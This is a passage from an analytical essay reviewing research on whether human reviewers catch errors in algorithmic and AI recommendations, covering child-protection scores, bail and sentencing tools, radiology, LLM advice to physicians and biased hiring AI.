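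Fear of blame is a popular explanation in Spain for why officials follow algorithmic recommendations. Martínez Cristóbal, in a qualitative study of VioGén and RisCanvi, argues that automation bias and the pressure to be cautious lead officials to set their own judgement aside. The study draws on laws, technical evaluations and institutional documents, which are a weak basis for claims about how officials think. Still, officials have a clear incentive not to lower a risk level. If a prisoner attacked someone while on leave, a validator who had lowered the prisoner's level would have to answer for it, while one who had confirmed it could point to the software. Nobody is likely to investigate a validator for keeping a harmless man at high risk.

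If fear of blame is the explanation, staff should raise levels much more readily than they lower them. VioGén can't be used to test this because its rules forbid lowering a level. RisCanvi's validators can depart from the computed level, so the Catalan government could check by splitting the 3.2% into increases and reductions.

Fear of blame could also make reviewers selective. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, an expert on the ethics of algorithms, told Pascual that some people hide behind an algorithm when it suits them and reject its suggestions when these clash with their prejudices. An official who does this might still have an ordinary agreement rate. Caution can also make people less willing to follow the software. The Pennsylvania judge who objected to eight more weeks in jail was worried about the harm that following the tool would cause.

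Trust in algorithms explains less than one might expect about how often people follow them. In focus groups for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), which used a version of RisCanvi, professionals did not want a fully automated system but saw a use for algorithms in training, making assessments more consistent and double-checking difficult cases. If Catalan validators feel the same way, they accept at least 95% of the results of a tool that they wouldn't trust to work alone. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, four of the judges were outspoken supporters of risk assessment, but only one of them regularly consulted the state's tool. One self-described "cheerleader" preferred the more detailed assessment that the county already used.

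Many of the other Pennsylvania judges barely knew about the recommendations they were ignoring. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic began just as the tool was due to be introduced. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. Another didn't believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Catalan staff, by contrast, get training in each risk factor, can email or phone a support team, and use the tool again every six months.

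A judge can have a high agreement rate without ever noticing the box on the form. For example, a judge who orders a report in every trial case will match the tool each time it recommends one.

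## What reviewers do when the recommendation is wrong

Agencies rarely keep a list of recommendations they know to be wrong, so most researchers studying how reviewers handle errors have planted the errors in experiments. In Pennsylvania, however, a computer fault produced such errors.

How well reviewers handle wrong recommendations varies widely. The Pennsylvania workers made good decisions about many families whose scores were far too low, while inexperienced radiologists in one experiment rated only a fifth of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The difference seems to depend largely on whether reviewers could check the recommendation against other information.

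### The score fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's hotline workers, who decide which calls to send for investigation, began to see risk scores in August 2016. Some time after the launch, a fault was discovered in how the scores were calculated. When a call came in, the software looked up the family in the county's databases, but some searches wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier referrals could appear to have none.

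De-Arteaga and colleagues reconstructed the correct scores by recalculating the inputs from the records and rerunning the same models. They compared each corrected score with the one on the worker's screen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because workers had no choice about those, which left 11,802 calls. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong.

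Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. If they had followed the displayed scores blindly, families with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct scores were. Families whose correct score would have triggered the "mandatory screen-in" label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale.

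Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated families less often than others with the same displayed score only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the software labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the false labels but also up to a third of the correct ones. Rejecting 43% is respectable, because each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. But workers evidently had many reasons for rejecting the label that had nothing to do with the fault.

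The workers heard the caller's account and could also open the records the software had misread, which still showed the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The software gave them a number without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or harmed. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

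The workers may never have realised that any score was wrong. Someone who listens to the caller and reads the file will often reach the decision a correct score would have supported, because the worker's judgement and the score depend on many of the same facts. This protects the family as well as spotting the error would, but it leaves the software unfixed.

A corrected score is also only what the model should have displayed, and it may still be wrong about a family. There is some separate evidence that the workers chose well. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the county should open a case and provide services. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

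Before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58% of the families who would have received a mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, an increase De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the tool. If a high score makes an investigation more likely, the increase should have been smaller for families with falsely low scores, but puzzlingly, it apparently wasn't.

Part of the explanation may be that some corrected scores are higher because the county investigated. The facts on file, including who the alleged perpetrator is, can change as a case develops, and an investigation is likely to reveal such changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did. Very large errors were also uncommon, so the rates for those cases are less certain.

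The direction of an error may matter elsewhere too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low. An agency that tests its reviewers with errors in only one direction could easily misjudge them.

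### Advice from language models

In the newest experiments, the advice often comes from a language model, which can give reasons and cite sources. People do better in these experiments than expected from the older research on automation bias, but they still accept a good deal of wrong advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered the same cases with and without a language model's advice, giving 736 pairs of answers. With the advice, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Nearly five answers improved for every one that got worse, or about 110 compared with a little over 20.

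When physicians' first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time (a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%) and switched 35% of the time. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched 64% of the time. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, people judging hotel reviews switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, presumably because they knew the subject.

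Physicians were more likely to follow advice that came with a supporting citation, whether it was right or wrong. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 34% when it had none. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer only 35% of the time if it had a citation, compared with 92% if it didn't. Perhaps they took the citation as a sign that the answer was reliable instead of checking it. Answers with citations may also have differed in other ways, such as sounding more convincing, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

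Reviewers can also catch most of the mistakes of a tool that is more accurate than they are. A court may issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, but the claim still has to meet certain legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked these requirements with or without an AI assistant. The assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. People who used it still caught most of its mistakes, and they generally did better than either the assistant alone or unaided people.

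They did accept some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided people had judged correctly. There were only a few such cases for each requirement, but they occurred across the requirements, and the gains from correct advice outweighed them. The task probably helped, because a reviewer who checks one stated requirement at a time knows what to look for, whereas someone who receives an overall risk level has to work out what might be wrong with it.

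*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy, all of whom received advice from an AI decision-support system. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice.

The public's 9% is 143 out of 1,592, which appears to be a share of all trials, including those with correct advice, so it doesn't mean that the public caught 91% of the errors. The experiment also tested only whether people follow a wrong instruction, not whether they notice a problem that the AI doesn't mention. Skitka's students often missed such problems.

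### Experience and false readings of medical scans

Studies of this question often use radiologists because experts can usually establish what a scan really shows. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

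*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment with brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 cases. They read each case once with AI and once without. In some cases, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table gives the results of both experiments by experience:

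| Reader's experience | Mammograms graded correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms graded correctly, suggestion wrong | Brain scans called clear, no AI | Same brain scans called clear, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the mammogram experiment, readers at all three experience levels did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so an audit of those cases alone would have shown no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong most of the time.

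The mammogram figures probably overstate the harm from the suggestions. They compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, and readers would have misgraded some mammograms even without a suggestion. The brain scan experiment avoids this problem because the same readers saw the same cases without AI. Very experienced readers called a scan clear just as often with the false findings as without them. But each percentage in that experiment comes from just 30 readings, so a few different answers would change the result considerably.

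Both experiments mainly illustrate what happens when AI shows the reader a wrong answer. It may be harder to catch an error when the AI marks nothing. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists in another study typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at those cases. This suggests that some of them looked less carefully and so had less chance of seeing anything that would make them disagree with the AI, rather than seeing the cancer and deferring to the software.

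A low VioGén level could have the same effect on an officer deciding whether to phone a neighbour. If she treats "low" as a reason to stop asking questions, she won't find the information that would have led her to raise the level.

### Biased advice about job applicants

Recommendations can also be wrong in a way that is visible only across many cases. Employers often say that a person checks their hiring software for discrimination, but a reviewer who sees one shortlist at a time may find nothing obvious to correct.

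Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five applicants to interview for each of several jobs. Four applicants had similar qualifications. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth had to choose two applicants from one racial group and one from the other. Participants had four minutes per job, and each did the task four times: without AI, with even-handed AI, with moderately biased AI and with severely biased AI.

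For well-paid jobs, people who got no advice favoured the White applicants 49% of the time. The rate rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only applicants from the other group. People followed the AI's bias in both directions, including when it contradicted common stereotypes.

The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models ranked similar résumés. At that level, people's choices closely matched the AI's preferences, with no statistically significant difference. They departed significantly from the advice only when the bias was severe, and then by only 9 to 15 percentage points. This fits the idea that errors have to be visible for people to correct them. With severe bias, the AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other, which an attentive person could notice. Moderate bias appears only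 as a pattern across many decisions, but each participant saw it once.

The AI influenced even participants who rated its recommendations as poor. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-White applicants. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, although most participants had little.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and told them about the discrimination in advance (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). From each of 12 pairs of real people, the professionals chose one to "hire" or lend money to. The applicants had already done an arithmetic task or played a lending game, and the professionals earned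 more if they chose someone who had done well.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

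The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory systems equally often, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still changed the results. People without AI tended to favour women, while people with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

These professionals disagreed with the AI often, but no more often with the system they knew was biased than with the other one, so their disagreement did not filter out its bias. Frequent disagreement is therefore not, by itself, a sign of good oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues call the professionals' disagreement algorithm aversion, because they would have earned more by following either AI.

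The generic AI's advice was wrong because it discriminated, but following it was profitable, which also complicates the result. By the researchers' estimates, the generic AI predicted performance with about 92% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair AI. In later interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Some may have recognised the discrimination but not thought it was their job to stop it.

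People can also follow advice selectively, when it suits their prejudices. In a study cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias, since participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human predictions. Such reviewers might catch many errors overall but miss those that harm one group.

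Experience therefore seems to help with some errors and not others. A radiologist with years of practice has seen thousands of scans and later learned what many of them showed. A recruiter rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have done, and the professionals in Italy and Germany complained about this lack of feedback. Years in such a job may make people more confident without making them better at noticing bad advice.

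### When errors are rare

In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives this error rate as a reason the results do not carry over directly to practice. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a system that was wrong so often. If a tool errs in 1% of cases, its reviewer approves about 99 correct recommendations for every error and may go weeks without finding one.

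Rare errors are harder to catch even for a reviewer who stays fully alert. The signal detection formula from earlier makes it possible to estimate by how much. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.65, like the two in the earlier example, and suppose that missing an error and overriding needlessly are equally bad. If she always uses the best threshold, her results depend on the tool's error rate as follows:

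| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Evidence she should require before overriding (likelihood ratio) | Share of errors she catches |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 62% |
| 5% | 19 | 17% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.5% |

She is equally good at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones in all three rows. When errors are rare, most recommendations that look slightly odd are correct, so she needs much stronger evidence before she overrides one. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore greatly overestimate the share of errors the same people would catch at work.

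If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a needless override, her threshold falls to 1 even for the tool that errs 1% of the time. She would then catch about 80% of its errors but also reject about 20% of its correct recommendations. That is about 25 needless overrides for every error she catches, which few agencies would tolerate even if the errors were serious enough to justify it.

People may not adjust their thresholds so neatly. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that radiologists change theirs without realising it. If software sorts scans by risk, some reading lists will contain more cancers than usual, and radiologists reading them may start to judge the same features differently. A tool that is nearly always right could similarly change how readily people suspect a mistake.

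The calculation also assumes that the reviewer keeps looking, which the eye-tracking results give reason to doubt. Someone who has checked 200 correct recommendations has learned that checking rarely finds an error, so she may check the next one less thoroughly. Skitka's students missed many problems even when their aid failed on 12 of 100 events. Dratsch and colleagues used only one error rate, so their results can't show how much worse the radiologists would have done if wrong suggestions had been rarer.

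The Allegheny workers may have avoided this problem because they had to decide about every call rather than just look for wrong scores, and most calls gave them something to think about besides the score. Reviewers whose only task is to confirm a result are probably more likely to miss rare errors.

### From staged cases to daily work

The Allegheny result is an exception to Green's conclusion that human oversight mostly fails, and it comes from real decisions about children. But the field study and the experiments both have weaknesses, so the field study is not reason enough to dismiss the experiments.

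Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, writing about judges, point out that experiments simplify the information people have. A participant reading a summary on a screen misses things that a judge in court could notice, such as signs of remorse. That makes reviewers in experiments look worse than real ones. But the extra information can also mislead a judge who is tired or reads too much into a defendant's manner. Field studies include all of this, but they make it much harder to establish what would have happened otherwise.

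Online participants are also sometimes careless. In the hiring experiment, people chose the plainly unqualified applicant in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), although the AI never recommended that person. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials, so the least attentive decisions did not affect the results, but the remaining participants still had only $8.65 at stake and would not have to work with the person they chose. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that child protection workers may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of abuse. They also cite research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias.

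Other features of experiments make reviewers look better than they would at work. Participants know that someone is studying them, the session is short, and errors are usually frequent. We therefore can't treat the physicians' 65% and the radiologists' 20% to 46% as estimates of what would happen in a hospital, or tell whether they are too high or too low. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful. In both scan experiments, wrong suggestions affected inexperienced radiologists more than very experienced ones, and there is no obvious reason for this to be true only in a laboratory.

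Like the Allegheny workers, VioGén officers have information besides the software's output, because they have heard the woman's account themselves. If the software lost one of her answers, an officer could still notice that a "low" rating did not fit what the woman had said. But the officer would find it harder to confirm that suspicion, because Spanish officers can't see how many points each answer contributed, whereas the Allegheny workers could open records that contained the correct data.

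De-Arteaga and colleagues also wonder whether workers hired after the score was introduced would do as well as those who had learned the job without it. VioGén has been in use since 2007, so probably many of the officers who now confirm its risk levels have never assessed a case without it.

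## Whether overrides make decisions better

Reviewers who often override a recommendation are not rubber-stamping it, but their overrides may still not improve decisions. In one large American city, most bail judges' overrides of an algorithm were no better than random. A minority of judges did better than the algorithm, and they overrode it about as often as their colleagues.

### How to compare a judge with an algorithm

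Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Severity also distorts the comparison, because a judge who detains more people will see less crime regardless of her skill.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released miss court or commit a new offence. An algorithm that would release only 60 people could look better just because it is stricter. For a fair comparison, the algorithm should also release 80 people, those with the lowest risk scores. If the judge overrides only because she prefers to release more people, both groups of 80 should do equally well. If fewer than 16 of the algorithm's 80 would have missed court or committed a new offence, her overrides have made the decisions worse.

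The algorithm's 80 will include some people she detained, but her colleagues may have released people like them. Where a court assigns cases more or less at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so researchers can use outcomes from lenient judges to estimate how often the people detained by strict judges would have committed misconduct. Suppose judges who released 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants below the score cut-off saw misconduct rates of 12%, 13% and 14% among those they released. Extending that trend to a 100% release rate gives 15%, or 12 of the algorithm's 80 people. This judge's overrides would then have added four cases of misconduct. The estimate depends on the assignment really being random and on the trend continuing in a straight line beyond the most lenient judge's release rate.

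Researchers can also randomise the score itself, so that judges see it in some cases and not in others. Both groups then contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges release some of these people, which researchers can see, and needlessly impose bail on the rest, which they can't. But if the group with the score has one percentage point more successful releases, it must have one point less needless bail:

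change in needless bail = −(change in successful releases)

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to test whether a score improves decisions, even though the total number of wrong decisions is unknown.

### The Dane County trial

They applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, believe this trial was the first to randomise whether real judges saw a risk score. Soon after an arrest, a judge chooses between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age, the current charge and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised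 risk of violent crime. A separate formula turns these results into a recommendation.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew which numbers were pending, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the arrested person's job, family or ties to the area.

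Staff calculated the score in the odd-numbered cases too, so the researchers know what the software would have recommended. The interim data cover 1,891 cases, and an earlier version of the 2025 paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives the counts behind this table:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
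| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| All cash bail decisions | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge made the recommended decision in 75.5% of cases with the score and in 70% of cases without having seen the recommendation. The software therefore did not cause most of the agreement. If the score only pulled the judge towards its recommendation, the judge followed it in about one in five of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the rate for cases with the score as 70%, the figure quoted earlier, but it was 75.5%.

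The share of people who had to post bail barely changed, so the score mainly affected who had to post it. In the final results of *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), for example, 45% of people with a score of 5 for new crime got a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not.

These changes did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. In the counts from the first analysis by Imai and colleagues, 53.1% of people got a signature bond and committed no recorded new crime with the score, compared with 52.4% without it, so needless bail fell by 0.7 percentage points. The share who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, that is a little under two points fewer wrong decisions as measured by new crimes. But the margin of error on this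 rough calculation is about seven points either way, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data, adjusted for differences between cases, and also found no significant improvement.

The researchers then tested whether seeing the score helped the judge work out which recommendations to reject. If it had, more of the people released against a cash bail recommendation should have stayed out of trouble, without a matching rise in new crimes. They found no statistically significant evidence of this, or of better decisions to impose cash bail when the recommendation was release.

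The tool would have done worse on its own. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%, and always following the tool would have led to substantially more needless bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge's unaided decisions were clearly preferable to the tool's if one instance of needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. Llama 3, an open language model now well out of date, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

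This result is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Most people in the trial committed no new crime, so anyone who set bail less often than the tool would have set it needlessly in fewer cases, even if they had chosen at random whom to spare. The comparison does not control for severity, so it can't separate the judge's skill from leniency.

After a two-year follow-up of the whole trial, Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. In the group with the score, 28% of people committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers suggest that the PSA may have classified risk poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. They also suggest that bail may have had little effect on behaviour.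 They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court under one bail decision but not under another.

If that estimate is right, even a perfect judge could barely have changed the crime figures, so the lack of any effect is weak evidence about how carefully the judge reviewed the scores. If the scores were also poor, ignoring many of them may have been sensible.

The trial has other limits. The 2025 analysis covers only about 40% of the enrolled cases. Raji and Liu say a single judge took part, but Griffin and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", the county's name for the officials who run these hearings. The prosecution and defence also received the score in the even-numbered cases, so it may have changed the lawyers' arguments as well as the judge's thinking. The first analysis found some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for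 high-risk men, but Imai and colleagues consider this only suggestive.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does hold severity constant. It compares each bail judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, using the random-assignment method described above. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to introduce a pretrial risk score. Releases fell sharply at the score where the advice switched from release to detention, so the judges clearly noticed the recommendations. They also often overrode them, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

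On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with an algorithm releasing the same number of people. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience. The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. An auditor with only the override rates and the data the algorithm used would have had almost no chance of telling the groups apart.

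The difference seems to lie in how judges use facts that the algorithm doesn't have. Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the judges' release decisions from the recorded data alone. The skilled judges did better than the model that imitated them, so they apparently added something useful to the recorded data. The other judges did worse than the model that imitated them, which suggests that they were adding noise.

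The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly, and too little to aggravating factors that predict it well. After hearing that someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

In a survey, the skilled judges gave far more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The skilled judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling, and less likely to require money bail. A judge who knows that a defendant has no savings can see that even a small bail will keep him in jail, but a score based on his criminal record doesn't account for his savings.

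Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful minority is about six people. Angelova and colleagues allowed for chance variation when they estimated the size of that minority. But what those few judges have in common is much less certain than the poor average result, and Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the judges' reasoning suggestive.

More agreement would not necessarily have helped either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same economists found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

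### Who gets the benefit of discretion

Average accuracy can hide unequal treatment. In the Virginia sentencing study mentioned earlier, by Stevenson and Doleac, the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the tool's advice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. All of these except race were associated with more lenient sentences. Pruss adds that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score.

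Yet the same discretion protected some young people from longer sentences. Risk tools tend to give young defendants high scores because they reoffend more often, so strict adherence to Virginia's tool would have lengthened their sentences. Judges often declined to follow it, which also lost some of the tool's benefits. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that always following its advice on alternatives to prison would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment overall, with slightly more reoffending. Their estimate is tentative because they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people within each score group, reoffending would have risen more.

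Equal recommendations can produce unequal results if judges override them more often for one group. In the study of Kentucky's bail reform described earlier, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial releases. This disparity would not be visible in an overall override rate. If judges reject, for example, 20% of lenient recommendations for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants, the average may look reasonable.

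In later work, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30–40% more likely. This is consistent with the finding that total releases did not rise, since judges can follow the advice in close cases and become stricter elsewhere. It also means that the unequal overrides in Kentucky were not simply a sign that judges ignored the tool.

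Allegheny County is the main counterexample. In a study summarised by Pruss, Cheng and colleagues examined the call workers who screen reports of child neglect there. The county's algorithm alone would have sent a larger share of Black children than white children for investigation. The workers narrowed that gap by considering each family's situation as a whole and adjusting for limitations they knew the algorithm had. Workers in the same role also made good decisions about many families during the score fault.

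A narrower gap doesn't by itself prove that the workers chose the right families. They could have narrowed it by ignoring some real danger to Black children or by investigating more white families needlessly. Ruling that out would require data on what happened to the children afterwards. Still, the Allegheny result is evidence against the claim that human discretion always adds prejudice to an otherwise neutral score. The workers knew that the score reflected families' past contact with public services and could allow for it, whereas the Kentucky judges had a recommendation to be lenient and applied it selectively.

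### When an override changes the outcome

Prison and parole agencies can be misled if they judge overrides by whether the final risk levels predict new arrests better or worse than the software's original ones. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) shows why, using data on people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Software gave each person a score from 1 to 10, which led to a recommendation of standard, high or specialised supervision. Parole officers could choose a different level.

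Officers overrode the level for 26% of the 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between levels, raising it for 1,254 and lowering it for 941. Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the people whose level officers raised, compared with 62% of those whose level stayed the same. Judged purely as predictions, the harsher overrides look like mistakes, because officers apparently raised the level for people who were less likely than average to be arrested.

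Assamidanov and Powell conclude instead that the closer supervision worked. They estimate that raising the supervision level reduced new arrests, while lowering it had no significant effect. If they are right, a test of predictive accuracy would count an officer's override as a mistake when it prevented a crime.

I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the Georgia effect. The method assumes that the agency assigned officers to parolees at random, but the paper is unclear about how the agency made those assignments. One of the two researchers also works for the agency. Even a reliable effect would not prove that officers chose well. If closer supervision reduces arrests for almost anyone, an officer could get the same result by raising supervision levels at random. Her judgement is good only if the people she chooses benefit more than others with the same score would have.

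The parolees whose level officers raised had more convictions for violence, which the score did not count directly, and had spent longer in prison, but had fewer drug arrests. Officers may have cared more about preventing a violent crime than about preventing any arrest. Black parolees made up 65% of the people whose level was raised, but 57% of those whose level stayed the same. The figures don't show whether the difference in violent histories explains this gap.

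### Is it noise, or a different aim?

On one reading, most discretion adds noise and bias, and organisations should allow less of it. The bail study is the best evidence for this. Angelova and colleagues also cite research in which managers who often overrode a job test made worse hires. In another study they cite, most of the departures doctors made from guidelines for a heart condition were not justified by differences between patients.

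Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions with a machine-learning model. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk people facing serious ones, probably because the current charge is the most noticeable fact in the file.

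The other reading is that researchers are evaluating judges only on how well they predict risk, when sentencing judges also weigh other factors. When a Virginia judge gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence despite a high risk score, she may accept the prediction but think that young people are less to blame. In that case, it would be wrong to count her override as a prediction error. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, where a decision serves a goal that the outcome data don't measure.

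Departures can also reflect knowledge. Angelova and colleagues mention research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't apply.

The strength of this defence depends on what the law asks the reviewer to decide. In the bail study, judges could lawfully consider only the risk of missed court dates and new offences, so they can't defend poor predictions by citing proportionate punishment. The results also held for different definitions of misconduct and across groups of defendants. The defence is much stronger in sentencing. It doesn't excuse racial disparities in any setting, because treating defendants differently by race is not a legitimate aim. A judge might still answer that two defendants with the same score can differ in ways the data omit, but she should then be able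 to say how they differed.

The quality of the tool matters just as much. Overriding a good algorithm at random makes decisions worse, while overriding a poor one may do little harm. This probably helps explain why the Dane County judge compares well with the PSA and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city compare badly with their tool, although the difference in method matters too. Rambachan reanalysed Kleinberg's data with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Replacing the judges with an algorithm improved decisions in the cases where they made such mistakes, but replacing them in every case had mixed results that depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

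### Override evidence worth having

These studies suggest that an agency should evaluate reviewers individually. In the bail study, an average would have hidden the six or so judges whose overrides improved decisions, and a ban on overrides would have blocked theirs along with everyone else's. The agency should compare each reviewer with the algorithm at the same level of severity, or it will reward people for being lenient or strict. If a reviewer handles too few cases for this comparison, the agency may have to judge her by her reasons instead.

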